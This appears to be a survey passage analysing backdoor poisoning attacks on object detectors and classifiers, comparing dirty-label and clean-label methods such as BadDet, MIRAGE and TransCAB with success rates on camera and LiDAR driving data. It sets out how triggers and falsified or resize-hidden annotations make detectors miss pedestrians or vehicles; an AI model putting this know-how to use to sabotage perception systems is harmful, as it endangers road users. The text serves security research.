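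For disappearance, BadDet counts a person as vanished if the detector's confidence drops from above 0.5 to below it. It then divides by all the people in the test annotations, including those the detector would have missed anyway. In the earlier example, the detector misses 160 of 200 triggered pedestrians, but it would have missed 40 of them without the trigger. The success rate is therefore 120 out of 200, or 60%, compared with 80% under Armory's definition. This makes BadDet's disappearance figures conservative. Average confidence fell from above 0.75 without the trigger to below 0.22 with it.

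A trigger could hide a person from a detector just by covering part of them. Chan and colleagues tested for this by running the triggered images through clean detectors, and the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

### Why some goals are harder

Generation was the easiest goal, with the highest success rates in every row even though it used the fewest poisoned images and the smallest trigger. The detector only has to learn to label a certain pattern as a person, and on an empty stretch of road there is no real object whose features conflict with that label. The false boxes had an average confidence above 0.95.

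To make a person disappear, the trigger has to outweigh the features that the detector has learned from thousands of clean images to recognize as a person. Chan and colleagues consider learning to "offset" these features harder than learning the appearance of the trigger itself.

The disappearance attack also depends on how many objects there are to delete. Changing the chosen class from "person" to "sheep" lowered its success rate on Faster R-CNN from 67.3% to 37.2%, because only 1% of the images could be poisoned. The other three attacks did about as well as before or better, at 98.7% for generation, 85.2% for regional misclassification and 69.4% for global misclassification. This makes sense, since an attacker can add a false sheep to any image and relabel any object as a sheep, but can delete only the sheep that are already there.

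Regional misclassification counts as successful only if the detector still finds the object but gets its class wrong. Its lower success rates on COCO are at least partly due to the dataset's many small objects, which the poisoned detectors often failed to find.

In the global attack, a single trigger has to affect objects elsewhere in the image. Chan and colleagues say that this makes it less successful than the regional attack with the same detector and dataset. Their results mostly support this, but both attacks have a 75.7% success rate for YOLOv3 on VOC. The gap between the attacks is wider for Faster R-CNN than for YOLOv3, at 27 percentage points compared with zero on VOC and 15 compared with 11 on COCO. One possible reason is that Faster R-CNN classifies each proposal from the features inside it, which contain less information about a distant trigger, but two detectors are too few to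 establish this. Placing the trigger in the corner seems unimportant, since moving it to random positions in both the training and the test images only reduced the success rate on Faster R-CNN from 61.5% to 58.9%.

The order of the remaining goals is less clear. Disappearance scored 17 points higher than regional misclassification for Faster R-CNN on COCO but lower in the other three rows. The poisoning rates and triggers also differed between the attacks, so the table can't show how the goals would compare under equal conditions.

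### Making any object disappear

Luo and colleagues tried to hide objects of every class with a poisoning rate of 5%. They define a sample as one object and its annotation, so the rate seems to be a share of objects, not images. They tested three detectors on COCO and put a trigger on every object in the triggered test set.

| Detector | Clean images, normal training | Clean images, poisoned training | Triggered images, normal training | Triggered images, poisoned training |
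|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.4% | 36.9% | 35.2% | 10.6% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| TOOD | 41.7% | 41.1% | 39.2% | 13.5% |

All figures are mAP. The triggers alone lowered the scores of normally trained detectors by 2 to 4 points, so covering part of the object explains only a small part of the drop. Poisoning lowered scores on clean images by at most one point. Higher poisoning rates made the attack stronger but reduced clean accuracy.

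Luo and colleagues don't report a success rate, though, and Dunnett and colleagues point out that mAP also falls when boxes are duplicated or badly placed, so it is unclear how many objects vanished. Luo and colleagues also printed a trigger, stuck it on objects such as scissors and a mobile phone, and photographed them. The poisoned Sparse R-CNN failed to detect these objects in the examples shown, but Luo and colleagues don't give a rate for this test either.

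They argue that people are unlikely to notice the false annotations because annotators often miss objects in crowded images.

### Deleted boxes in LiDAR scenes

The first backdoor attack on LiDAR detectors also deleted boxes. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues wanted to hide a vehicle from an approaching self-driving car. They placed a cluster of points on the vehicle's roof, like those an object carried there would produce, and deleted the vehicle's entry from the annotations. In the street scene, this would remove the parked car's class, centre, size and direction but keep the pedestrian's entry.

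Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who contributes recordings to a company that collects data from car owners. They say the owners usually annotate such data themselves. If so, the attacker can falsify the bounding boxes without breaking into anything. Parsons and Li's argument that outsiders have no natural way to reach the annotations wouldn't apply to this kind of project unless the company reviewed what it received.

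The attacker also knows the victim's architecture and trains a substitute model to find the spot on the roof where the trigger changes the vehicle's features most. Parsons and Li list the attack as needing no such knowledge, which doesn't match this description. However, the attack can work without it. With 14% of the training scenes poisoned, the attack hid 92% of the vehicles from a detector called PIXOR when the trigger was at the chosen spot, and 74% when it was at random positions on the roof. These figures include any vehicles that PIXOR would have missed without the trigger. In the main comparison, the share of vehicles found in clean scenes fell by at most 7 percentage points.

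The optimised attack still hid more than half of the vehicles when only 2% of the scenes were poisoned. At 14%, it hid 83% of vehicles from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet, another LiDAR detector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that VoxelNet may have resisted the attack better because its training varies the data artificially, which could help it learn more robust features of vehicles.

They also calculated how each cell in PIXOR's input, a grid recording where the point cloud contains points, affected the detector's confidence that a particular vehicle was there. Points at the trigger's position strongly reduced that confidence. This result is for a single vehicle, but it fits the explanation above, in which training on deleted boxes makes the trigger count as evidence against an object.

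Zhang and colleagues then drove a car with a LiDAR sensor towards a parked sedan that had a real object on its roof. The poisoned PIXOR missed the sedan in 96% of 187 frames with a cargo bag and in 97% of 130 frames with an exercise ball. When the sedan was moving, PIXOR missed it in 95% of 256 frames. The trigger worked outside a simulation, but tests on the same sedan provide little evidence of how it would work on other vehicles.

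A second version of the attack doesn't change the real vehicles' boxes. It adds clusters of points that don't look like vehicles to a person but produce vehicle-like features in the substitute model. The triggers go on these clusters, which have no boxes. In the simulated tests, this version hid 75% of the vehicles, compared with 92% for the basic version, probably because the clusters imitate real vehicles imperfectly. Parsons and Li class the whole attack as dirty-label, but this version changes no existing annotation. The annotations are also correct if the clusters count as background, which is what they look like.

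### Resized boxes and later LiDAR attacks

*BadLiDet* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack that makes small changes to the raw point cloud. According to Parsons and Li, it doesn't need a trigger of a particular shape and has a high success rate on several detector designs. They place it among attacks that use false annotations to remove objects or alter their boxes.

*MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) deletes boxes in one version of its attack and resizes them in another. Resizing keeps the entry and its class but changes the dimensions. For example, the attacker could halve the parked car's length, width and height, from 4.2 × 1.8 × 1.5 metres to 2.1 × 0.9 × 0.75 metres. The detector would still learn that there is a car, but the box-size term of the loss would train it to predict a box that is too small. A box with half of each dimension has an eighth of the volume,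 so even if its centre were right, its IoU with the true box would be 0.125, which would count as a miss at the usual thresholds.

The MOBA attack focuses on making a simulated trigger reflect laser light as a real one does. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned 15% of KITTI's training scenes and tested the detectors on about 500 recordings, using a physical trigger on a vehicle. For resizing, they define the success rate as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, so it isn't comparable with a share of vehicles hidden. They report rates of 93.9% on VoxelNet, 94.0% on SECOND and 90.2% on PointPillars. On VoxelNet, the rate fell to 70% when they poisoned only 5% of the scenes.

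Chaturvedi and colleagues also retested the two earlier LiDAR attacks on the same recordings. Averaged over the three detectors, BadLiDet reached about 45% and Zhang and colleagues' attack about 39%. Zhang and colleagues had measured 96% and 97% on the road, but they had used bulky objects as triggers and deleted the boxes. Chaturvedi and colleagues used their own flat trigger instead and measured how much the boxes shrank. The retest therefore shows that the older methods adapt poorly to MOBA's trigger and goal, but not that the original attacks fail.

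When a detector combines LiDAR with a camera, the same three-dimensional boxes annotate the data from both sensors. An attacker can therefore put the trigger in only one sensor's data and still make the annotations false for both. BadFusion puts the trigger in the camera image, leaves the LiDAR points unchanged, and resizes or removes the boxes. Attacking a combined detector this way is harder than attacking a camera-only detector, because the combined detector uses only the parts of the image that line up with LiDAR points and so loses most of the trigger.

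MOBA puts the trigger in the LiDAR data and leaves the camera image clean. On MVX-Net, a detector that uses both sensors, it reached 95.9% for resizing but only 58.3% for disappearance. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that disappearance is inherently harder, yet on VoxelNet, which uses only LiDAR, they report 95.3% for disappearance and 93.9% for resizing. The camera may explain the lower disappearance figure on MVX-Net, since the unaltered image still shows the car, though it gives less information about the car's exact size.

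## How clean-label poisoning works with the annotations left intact

A dirty-label attacker can put a trigger on a pedestrian and delete the pedestrian's box, which gives the detector an example of the mistake the attacker wants. A clean-label attacker has to leave the box in place, so the same image would teach the detector that a pedestrian with a trigger is still a pedestrian. The attacker must instead put the trigger where the correct annotation already matches the output they want.

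Cheng and colleagues put triggers in two kinds of places where the correct annotation already suits the attack. The first is empty ground, which correctly has no box. The detector can learn to treat a trigger there as evidence that no object is present, and the attacker can later use the trigger to make objects disappear. The second is a real object of the attacker's chosen class, which correctly has a box with that class. The detector can learn to treat a trigger on it as evidence for the class, and the attacker can later use the trigger to generate false objects.

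### Triggers on empty ground

For the disappearance attack, Cheng and colleagues scatter triggers over the unannotated parts of the training images. The loss that Redmon and colleagues used for the original YOLO shows what a detector learns from them. One of its terms covers the predicted boxes that aren't responsible for any object:

$$L_{noobj} = \lambda_{noobj}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}_{ij}^{noobj}\,(C_{ij} - \hat{C}_{ij})^2$$

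Here $C_{ij}$ is the detector's confidence in box $j$ of grid cell $i$, and $\hat{C}_{ij}$ is the target, which is 0 for boxes without an object. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{ij}^{noobj}$ is 1 for those boxes and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda_{noobj}$ is 0.5.

Suppose the attacker puts a trigger on the empty road in the street scene. No annotated object has its centre in that grid cell, so the target confidence is 0. Early in training, the detector gives one of the cell's boxes a confidence of 0.4, which adds 0.5 × (0.4 − 0)² = 0.08 to the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to the confidence is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and because it is positive, training lowers the confidence. At a confidence of 0.1, the loss is only 0.005 and the derivative 0.1, so there is little left to correct.

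Training adjusts all the weights that contributed to the 0.4 confidence, including those that respond to the trigger. Roads, walls and skies vary from image to image, but the trigger looks the same every time and the target is always 0, so the detector can learn to treat the trigger as evidence that no object is present. If it does, putting the trigger on a pedestrian may also lower the detector's confidence.

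Faster R-CNN's proposal network can learn the same association through its anchors. An anchor over a trigger on empty ground is a negative example, so its loss is $-\ln(1 - p_i)$, which shrinks as the objectness score $p_i$ falls. If the trigger later lowers the scores of all the anchors around a pedestrian, none of them becomes a proposal, so the classifying network never receives the pedestrian. However, Ren and colleagues compute this loss on only 256 randomly chosen anchors per image, out of thousands, so most anchors over a trigger don't contribute to the loss in any one pass.

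The derivation fits some newer detectors better than others. *YOLOv3* (2018) reports that the detector still has an objectness score, but learns it by logistic regression instead of squared error, and that a box without an object incurs no other loss. *Student Classroom Behavior Recognition Based on Improved YOLOv8s* (2026) explains that YOLOv8 has neither anchors nor a separate objectness output. The argument therefore applies to YOLOv8 only by analogy, with training pushing down the class scores themselves in background regions. In DETR, the classification loss for "no object" predictions has only a tenth of the usual weight, as *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) notes.

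### Triggers on real objects

For the generation attack, Cheng and colleagues put the trigger in the centre of real objects of the chosen class, which is "hair dryer" in their main experiment. The confidence target at the trigger is now the IoU between the predicted and annotated boxes, and the class target is "hair dryer". A detector that learns to associate the trigger with hair dryers may later report one when the trigger appears on an empty road.

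The detector could also ignore the trigger, because it can learn to recognize hair dryers without it. Cheng and colleagues make this less likely by poisoning every hair dryer in the training set. The trigger is then a completely reliable clue, and it is probably easier to learn than the varied shapes of hair dryers.

### The situation missing from the training data

The table compares the detector's training data with its input during the attack. The attacker's chosen class is "pedestrian" for generation and "car" for misclassification.

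| Goal | Dirty-label training example | Clean-label training example | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | pedestrian with trigger, no box | empty road with trigger, no box | pedestrian with trigger |
| Generation | empty road with trigger, "pedestrian" box | pedestrian with trigger, "pedestrian" box | empty road with trigger |
| Misclassification | pedestrian with trigger, "car" box | car with trigger, "car" box | pedestrian with trigger |

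Every dirty-label training example shows the same situation as the attack, so the detector learns the planted behaviour by fitting its training data. For example, when Chan and colleagues delete a box, they train the detector to output nothing for an object with a trigger. Clean-label examples never show the attack situation, so Cheng and colleagues, who train the detector with the trigger only on background, rely on it to generalise to objects. An attacker could avoid relying on generalisation by having the detector train on a different image from the one the annotator saw, as TransCAB does by exploiting the way victims shrink images.

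A simplified detector shows why this generalisation isn't guaranteed. Suppose it adds up the evidence for an object and turns the sum $s$ into a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A pedestrian contributes +3 and bare road −3, which gives confidences of 0.95 and 0.05. If an attacker adds a trigger to a pedestrian and deletes the pedestrian's box, the loss stays high until the trigger contributes about −6, which lowers the confidence to 0.05. If the attacker instead puts the trigger on bare road, the confidence is already 0.05 even if the trigger contributes nothing. The detector can therefore fit clean-label training data whether or not it learns that the trigger strongly suppresses objects.

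Detectors seem to learn to suppress objects, probably early in training. At that stage a detector can't reliably tell road from pedestrian, so its confidence on background is often too high, and learning a pattern that recurs there is an easy way to reduce the loss. Cheng and colleagues tested YOLOv3 after each pass through the training data. The disappearance attack had a very high success rate after the first pass, and the generation attack took slightly longer. They suspect that detectors easily associate a trigger with background because much of the background is simple texture, such as brick walls and calm water, whereas a class has more abstract features.

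They also mapped the scores inside two poisoned detectors. When an object carried the trigger, YOLOv3's confidence and the objectness score of Faster R-CNN's proposal network both dropped at the object's position. These maps show only a few examples, but they fit the explanation that the detector treats the object as background.

### Why real classes are harder to swap

Misclassification requires more than either of the other goals. Dunnett and colleagues say the attacker must suppress detections of the object's original class and then replace them with detections of the chosen class. Labelling a pedestrian with a trigger as a "car" trains the detector to do both. Putting triggers on correctly annotated cars might train the detector to treat the trigger as evidence of a car, but no training example penalises it for still reporting the pedestrian.

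Many detectors also score each class independently, so a higher score for "car" doesn't lower the score for "pedestrian", and the same object can be detected as both. This happens even with false annotations. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated BadDet's regional misclassification attack on COCO, their three detectors still detected 45% to 76% of the triggered objects as their original class.

To make objects disappear, an attack only has to suppress detections, and the detector can learn to do this for every class at once from triggers placed on background. Generating an object on empty ground requires only a new detection, since there is no original object to suppress. Cheng and colleagues attempted both of these goals but not misclassification.

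### Results on COCO

Cheng and colleagues trained four detectors on COCO's 118,000 training images and tested them on its 5,000 validation images. The poisoning rate, measured as a percentage of training images, varied widely for the disappearance attack. For the generation attack it was always 0.16%, or about 190 images, because so few images contain a hair dryer. The control columns show how often the same triggers worked on detectors trained on clean data.

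| Detector | Poisoning rate, disappearance | Disappearance | Control | Generation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 6.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 2.5% | 96.3% | 0% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 1.6% | 94.2% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 2.5% | 91.9% | 0.4% |

In the controls, the triggers had little effect without poisoning, so the detectors learned the planted behaviour from the correctly annotated data. Clean mAP fell by at most 0.9 points.

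Generation attacks succeeded more often than disappearance attacks on every detector, even though YOLOv3 took longer to learn generation. Generation also succeeded more often among BadDet's dirty-label attacks. In both cases, this is probably because a trigger on empty background doesn't have to override the visual features of a real object.

The disappearance attack worked worst on DETR and Faster R-CNN, even though every training image contained triggers. DETR's low weight for "no object" and Faster R-CNN's sampling of anchors might both weaken what these detectors learn from background. No experiment has isolated either possible cause, and the detectors differ in many other ways.

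An attacker who supplies only part of the data could not poison every image, so the results for YOLOv3 at lower poisoning rates are more informative. With 5% to 50% of the images poisoned, the success rate for disappearance stayed between 91.9% and 93.5%. At 1%, which is still about 1,200 images, it fell to 43.9%. The attack seems to need poisoned background in a minimum share of the images, between 1% and 5% in this setup.

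The tests covered only objects at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger. This size limit keeps the trigger from hiding the object, but it also means the results don't apply to small or distant objects. The triggers had a fixed size in both training and testing, and the attack was much weaker when Dunnett and colleagues retested it with triggers scaled to the objects.

The poisoned detector also responded to triggers in images outside COCO. On BDD100K, a dataset of driving images, Cheng and colleagues measured success rates of 97.5% for disappearance and 91.2% for generation, without further training. In another experiment, they planted both attacks in one detector with two different patterns, and the success rates were 92.0% for disappearance and 98.7% for generation.

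The generation results come from rare classes. Toasters and scissors gave 98.3% and 99.6%, about the same as hair dryers. People appear in a large share of COCO's images, so an attacker who could poison only a few images would have to leave most of those with people without triggers, and the detector would be less likely to rely on the trigger pattern.

The small drop in mAP could also hide damage to the chosen class. If the detector relies on the trigger to recognise hair dryers, it may miss those without it. COCO has 80 classes, so even a 40-point fall in the average precision for hair dryers would lower the mAP by only half a point. Cheng and colleagues report the mAP over all classes but give no separate figure for the poisoned class.

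### Methods inherited from image classification

Attacks on image classifiers can be much less effective with correct labels when the attacker poisons only a small part of a class. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) ran the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with "bird" as the attacker's chosen class. They poisoned 25 of the 50,000 training images. The attack succeeded 88.1% of the time with false labels, and 2.6% of the time when they put the same kind of trigger only on real birds and kept the labels correct.

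Their explanation is that a picture of a bird already contains enough features to justify the label, so the classifier tends to learn those features and ignore the trigger. A dirty-label example works better because the trigger is the only thing in a picture of a truck that would explain the label "bird". The clean-label version passed 90% only when 70% of the bird images carried the trigger, and by then accuracy on ordinary birds had dropped from 94% to around 85%. An average over 80 classes could hide a drop like this in one class.

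Later methods try to make the trigger, or something equivalent to it, easier to learn from fewer images. Turner and colleagues distorted the images of the chosen class to make their natural features harder to learn, then added the trigger. Feature collision leaves the trigger out of the training images and instead makes the network represent pictures of birds much like pictures of trucks with a trigger. A related method matches gradients (the adjustments that the images cause in training) rather than representations. For either method to work well, the attacker generally needs data from other classes as well as the chosen one.

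Zeng and colleagues instead design a trigger that suits the chosen class. They train a substitute classifier $g$ on public images from other classes and fine-tune it on examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the chosen class $t$. They then look for the pattern $\delta$, limited to small changes in the pixels, that minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ell\big(g(x_k + \delta),\, t\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss. The resulting pattern makes pictures of birds look even more typically bird-like to the substitute. The victim's classifier then has a reason to learn the trigger along with the natural features, since both point to the same class.

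With the same 25 images, this attack succeeded 97.4% of the time. It also transferred well between models, succeeding at least 82% of the time in each of nine pairings of substitute and victim architectures. These rates depend partly on the fact that Zeng and colleagues amplified the trigger before adding it to the test images.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, 2026) uses ordinary objects, such as sunglasses or a tennis ball, as triggers. The attack alters correctly labelled images, without showing the trigger object in them, so that a classifier trained on them ends up close to one trained on dirty-label data. It requires access to the training data and knowledge of the victim model's architecture. *Checkerboard* (2026) generates its trigger from a fixed formula and needs no substitute model. Its attack outperformed earlier clean-label attacks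 that also limited the size of the changes, which suggests that optimisation may not be essential.

All of these results are for classifiers. In a detector's training data, a trigger takes up only a small part of a scene that may contain many other objects.

### MIRAGE and the LiDAR test

Parsons and Li adapted Zeng and colleagues' idea to LiDAR detectors in MIRAGE, which is meant to make a detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. They start with a random cluster of points $\delta$, add it to scenes $x$ that contain cars, and adjust the points' positions to minimise

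$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[L_{cls} + L_{loc} + L_{den}\right]$$

The three terms are all computed from a substitute detector's output. They reward a confident car detection, a position close to the cluster, and several candidate boxes nearby. The attacker then adds the finished cluster to real cars in a few training scenes. The cars' boxes and classes remain correct, but the victim's detector can learn to treat the cluster as a sign of a car.

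Parsons and Li poisoned 16 of 3,260 KITTI training frames, or 0.5%, and used the data to fine-tune a PointPillars detector already trained on KITTI. They put the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in separate test frames. They counted an attack as misclassification if the detector no longer found the original object but reported a car within 3 metres of the trigger, and as disappearance if it found neither. For comparison, they poisoned another detector with a random cluster of the same size and tested it with that cluster. They also ran both attacks on the voxel-based detector SECOND.

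| Detector | Trigger | Misclassification | Disappearance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | optimised | 73% | 26% | 99% |
| PointPillars | random | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| SECOND | optimised | 47.5% | 27% | 74.5% |
| SECOND | random | 56.5% | 27.5% | 84% |

On PointPillars, optimising the trigger clearly increased misclassification. It worked better on cyclists (83%) than on pedestrians (63%), which Parsons and Li attribute to pedestrians having fewer LiDAR points. Optimisation did not change how often the detector lost the original object, because the random trigger already caused this every time.

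It is unclear how much the poisoning contributed, because Parsons and Li report no test of either trigger on an unpoisoned detector. Their illustrated example compares an unpoisoned detector on normal scenes with a poisoned one on scenes with triggers, so it can't separate the effect of the poisoning from that of the trigger. A dense ball of extra points around a pedestrian may prevent detection without any backdoor. The optimised trigger might even make an unpoisoned detector report a car, since it has that effect on the substitute. The random-trigger comparison can't rule this out because both of its detectors were trained on poisoned data.

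Parsons and Li also varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% (about three frames) to 15%, along with the trigger's size and density. Misclassification rose with the poisoning rate, reaching at most 83%, so the poisoning probably contributes to it. The total share of lost objects varied much less and exceeded 80% in most settings, which indirectly suggests that the trigger's physical bulk causes much of the disappearance. If so, MIRAGE largely avoids the difficulty of suppressing the original class, because the trigger hides the pedestrian and the poisoning only has to teach the detector to report a car there.

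The poisoned PointPillars was also less accurate on clean scenes, with an mAP of 57.5%, 6.1 points below the original detector's. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of this loss to fine-tuning, because the original detector had not been fine-tuned and the detector with the random trigger lost even more, 7.7 points. That is plausible, but both fine-tuned detectors learned from poisoned data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of poisoning. A detector fine-tuned on clean frames would have been the right baseline. Whatever the cause, a developer who saw a 6-point drop after fine-tuning would have reason to investigate.

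The results on SECOND are weaker evidence that optimisation helps. Parsons and Li poisoned 10% of the frames, twenty times the rate for PointPillars, and counted false cars up to 5 metres from the trigger. The random trigger still caused more misclassification than the optimised one. All the figures in the table include car detections with confidence as low as 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the optimised trigger did better on SECOND (25.5% against 8.0%), so optimisation seems to produce more confident false cars. A stricter threshold also turns some misclassifications on PointPillars into disappearances, so the 73% figure would be lower.

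With 200 test objects per trigger, the difference between two triggers has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 31-point gap on PointPillars is far too large to be sampling error, but the 9-point gap on SECOND could be. Retraining the same detector could also change the figures, but each result comes from a single training run, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The trigger existed only in software and always had the same number of points, whereas a real object reflects fewer laser pulses the farther away it is. A solid object would also hide some of what lies behind it, but the simulation left those points in place. The trigger that produced the 73% was wider than a pedestrian, and smaller versions caused much less misclassification. The device that Parsons and Li present as buildable by an attacker is much smaller and is designed to make a cyclist disappear.

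## Attacks that are hard to classify as dirty-label or clean-label

In papers on poisoned detectors, "clean" has at least three meanings. It can mean that the attacker did not edit the annotation file, that the annotation is true of the image the detector trains on, or that a reviewer who compares image and annotation sees no mismatch. An attack usually meets all three conditions or none. Cheng and colleagues put triggers on an empty road and leave the annotation file unedited, so its entries stay true and a reviewer sees no mismatch. Chan and colleagues put a trigger on a pedestrian and delete the pedestrian's box from the file, which makes the annotation false and leaves a mismatch that a reviewer could find.

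The published definitions use different criteria, so the same attack can be clean-label under one and not under another. If an image host with no access to the annotations pasted the second pedestrian into the street scene, the attack would be clean-label under NIST's definition, which depends on who controls the labels, but it would not meet Cheng and colleagues' requirement that the object counts match.

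Some papers use "clean-label" even more loosely. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes Luo and colleagues' disappearance attack as assuming clean labels, even though that attack uses a "poisoned annotation generator" to shrink the boxes of triggered objects to zero size.

### Images that change when they shrink

*TransCAB*, by the group that described MACAB, separates the three meanings most clearly. Most detectors take images of a fixed, fairly small size, so the training software shrinks larger photos. Common shrinking functions compute each pixel of the small image from only a few pixels of the large one. An attacker can therefore alter those few pixels so that the small image shows something else, while the large image still looks normal to a person. Other researchers had already used this weakness against image classifiers.

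Suppose the pedestrian in the street scene is visible only in the shrunken image and wears a particular T-shirt, which is the trigger. The full-size photo shows a parked car and a stop sign, and both are correctly annotated. After shrinking, the boxes still fit the car and the sign, but the person has no box, so the detector trains on that person as background. Later, the detector may miss anyone who wears the real T-shirt in front of the camera.

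In the misclassification attack, the full-size photo shows a dining table where the hidden person will appear. The annotation has a correct box with the class "dining table". After the photo is shrunk, the same box surrounds a person in the T-shirt.

If $r$ is the resizing function, the reviewer compares $x'$ with $y'$, while the detector trains on

$$\mathcal{L}(f(r(x')), y')$$

with the boxes in $y'$ scaled to the new size. In an ordinary dataset, resizing leaves the content of the photo alone, so an annotation that is true of $x'$ is also true of $r(x')$. *TransCAB* breaks this link.

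### Twenty images out of 14,041

The *TransCAB* experiments used 14,041 training images from Pascal VOC, of which 20 (0.14%) were poisoned. The researchers then filmed 16 videos (10,798 frames) of people wearing the T-shirt indoors and outdoors, and counted how often the detector missed the wearer. This count includes any frames in which the detector would have missed the person anyway.

The choice of the 20 images greatly affected the success rate. The researchers trained ten YOLOv4 detectors on randomly chosen sets and compared the images in two of those sets, which had success rates of 59.0% and 94.3%. They then selected images by criteria instead of at random. Three selected sets averaged 90.0%, 94.3% and 90.8% over the 16 videos. The 94.3% result matches the better random set to two decimal places, so it probably comes from that set, which had helped to suggest the criteria. That would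 leave two new tests of the criteria, both with success rates of about 90%.

The success rate also varied widely between scenes. With each of the three sets, it was 100% in at least one video and below 66% in another. Accuracy on ordinary VOC images hardly changed.

Success on other detectors varied more. Twenty images that had an average success rate of 91.6% on YOLOv4 had a rate of 86.4% on its predecessor, YOLOv3. At a larger input size, the same images had a success rate of 95.2% on YOLOv4 but only 36.1% on CenterNet, a detector without anchors.

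The result on CenterNet seems to be weak because CenterNet needs more poisoned images than YOLOv4. The images probably weren't suited only to YOLOv4, since the attacker fits them to an input size and a resizing function without using the detector. With 0.2% of the images poisoned, or about 28, a set selected by the same criteria reached 83.6% on CenterNet and 99.0% on YOLOv4. At 0.5%, both detectors were above 98%.

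Misclassification depended on the detector in a different way. Faster R-CNN labeled the wearer a dining table about 93% of the time after training on 20 poisoned images, while CenterNet did so less than 80% of the time even at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. *TransCAB* attributes this to how detectors sample their training examples. A person without a box can appear in many of the plentiful background examples, but a person with a false box appears only among the object examples, which make up a larger share of training for Faster R-CNN than for the other detectors.

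### The case for each label

The argument for calling *TransCAB* dirty-label is that the detector learns from a false annotation, in which a visible person has no box, as in BadDet's disappearance attack. *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), earlier work by the same group, pursued the same goal with a T-shirt. It openly modified the annotations of about 500 images, which gave the detector the same kind of training example as *TransCAB* does.

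A control experiment supports this. The researchers hid their images in unrelated VOC photos and kept the photos' correct annotations, so the boxes no longer fitted anything in particular once the photos were shrunk. For the misclassification attack, every photo contained a real dining table with a correct box, and the success rate was almost 0%. The disappearance attack still hid the wearer about as often as before. But whenever the wearer was in view, the detector also tended to miss other people and, in most cases, objects such as bicycles. These objects had also lacked proper boxes in the shrunken images. The detector therefore learned from how the annotations fitted the shrunken images, regardless of whether they were correct at full size.

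*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) exploits the same weakness to attack systems that find lane boundaries. These are not object detectors, but the study compares a visibly false annotation with one whose error is hidden. In one version of the attack, the annotation plainly shows a lane going the wrong way. In the other, the annotation is correct for the full-size image, but shrinking the image replaces the road with one that bends in the opposite direction and has two traffic cones beside it as the trigger.

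Han and colleagues measured the angle between the true and predicted directions of travel on images with the trigger. Averaged over different poisoning rates, the angle was 18.5° to 25.7° for the four models trained on openly false annotations and 21.3° to 34.9° with hidden false annotations, compared with at most 4.3° for unpoisoned models. The attack still worked when the false annotations were hidden, but the figures don't show which version is stronger because the two used different numbers of poisoned images. Han and colleagues call the hidden version a "clean-annotation" attack, but say its images become "wrongly annotated" after scaling.

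The argument for calling *TransCAB* clean-label is that the attack needs no false entry in any file. If the attacker posts the photos on the web, honest annotators working from the full-size versions will write the annotations the attack needs. Re-annotating everything from the full-size photos would therefore restore the boxes BadDet deleted but leave TransCAB's images just as harmful. A definition of clean-label based on whether the attacker controls the annotations, such as NIST's, covers the attacker who uses the web, but not a contractor who could falsify the annotations but writes correct ones.

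Whether the annotation is true also depends on the victim's settings. An image built for one input size may shrink normally at another, in which case the hidden person never appears and the annotation stays true. Nobody can therefore tell from the dataset alone whether the detector will train on false annotations.

Both labels are defensible, but using only one leaves out something important. "Dirty-label" is accurate about what the detector will learn, while "clean-label" is accurate about who could carry out the attack and what a review of the full-size photos would find.

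### Label-only attacks

The literature often calls label-only poisoning a "clean-image" attack, which is easy to confuse with "clean-label" but means nearly the opposite. Even specialists confuse the two. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) at one point blame a weakness of clean-image attacks on "the clean-label attack paradigm".

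Label-only poisoning is dirty-label by all three meanings, though there is some doubt about what a reviewer would conclude. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Clean-Image Backdoor* that false labels are hard to tell from ordinary labelling mistakes, and mention a Google dataset of emotions in which 30% of the entries were badly mislabelled. A reviewer might therefore notice a false label but assume it was a mistake. Software may also miss the poisoning. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, which looks for labels in which a trained model has little confidence, but their poisoned model was highly confident in the false labels because it had learned the pattern behind them.

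*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (Rong, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes triggers that the training images already contain. For example, an attacker could relabel every photo taken on a cloudy day, so that a classifier learns to connect clouds with the attacker's class. The actual method uses a simple scoring function to select the images to relabel. To activate the backdoor, the attacker later uses an image that already has the chosen feature or slightly alters one to add it.

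Most of these studies don't cover bounding boxes. Rong and colleagues tested only image classifiers. Xu and colleagues tested ordinary and multi-label classification, regression, and segmentation (which assigns a class to every pixel), but not detection. Segmentation is probably the closest to detection, because its output also shows where things are. When Xu and colleagues falsified 1% of the segmentation labels, the error between the model's output and the attacker's chosen output fell from 1.21 to 0.30.

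Chen and colleagues attacked models that list the classes present in an image but do not predict boxes, although they used the detection datasets VOC and COCO and named one of their goals "object disappearing". The trigger might be a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light appearing together, which makes the model leave "traffic light" off its list. The attack succeeded up to 98.2% of the time, but a detector would also have to learn which traffic light to ignore if there were several.

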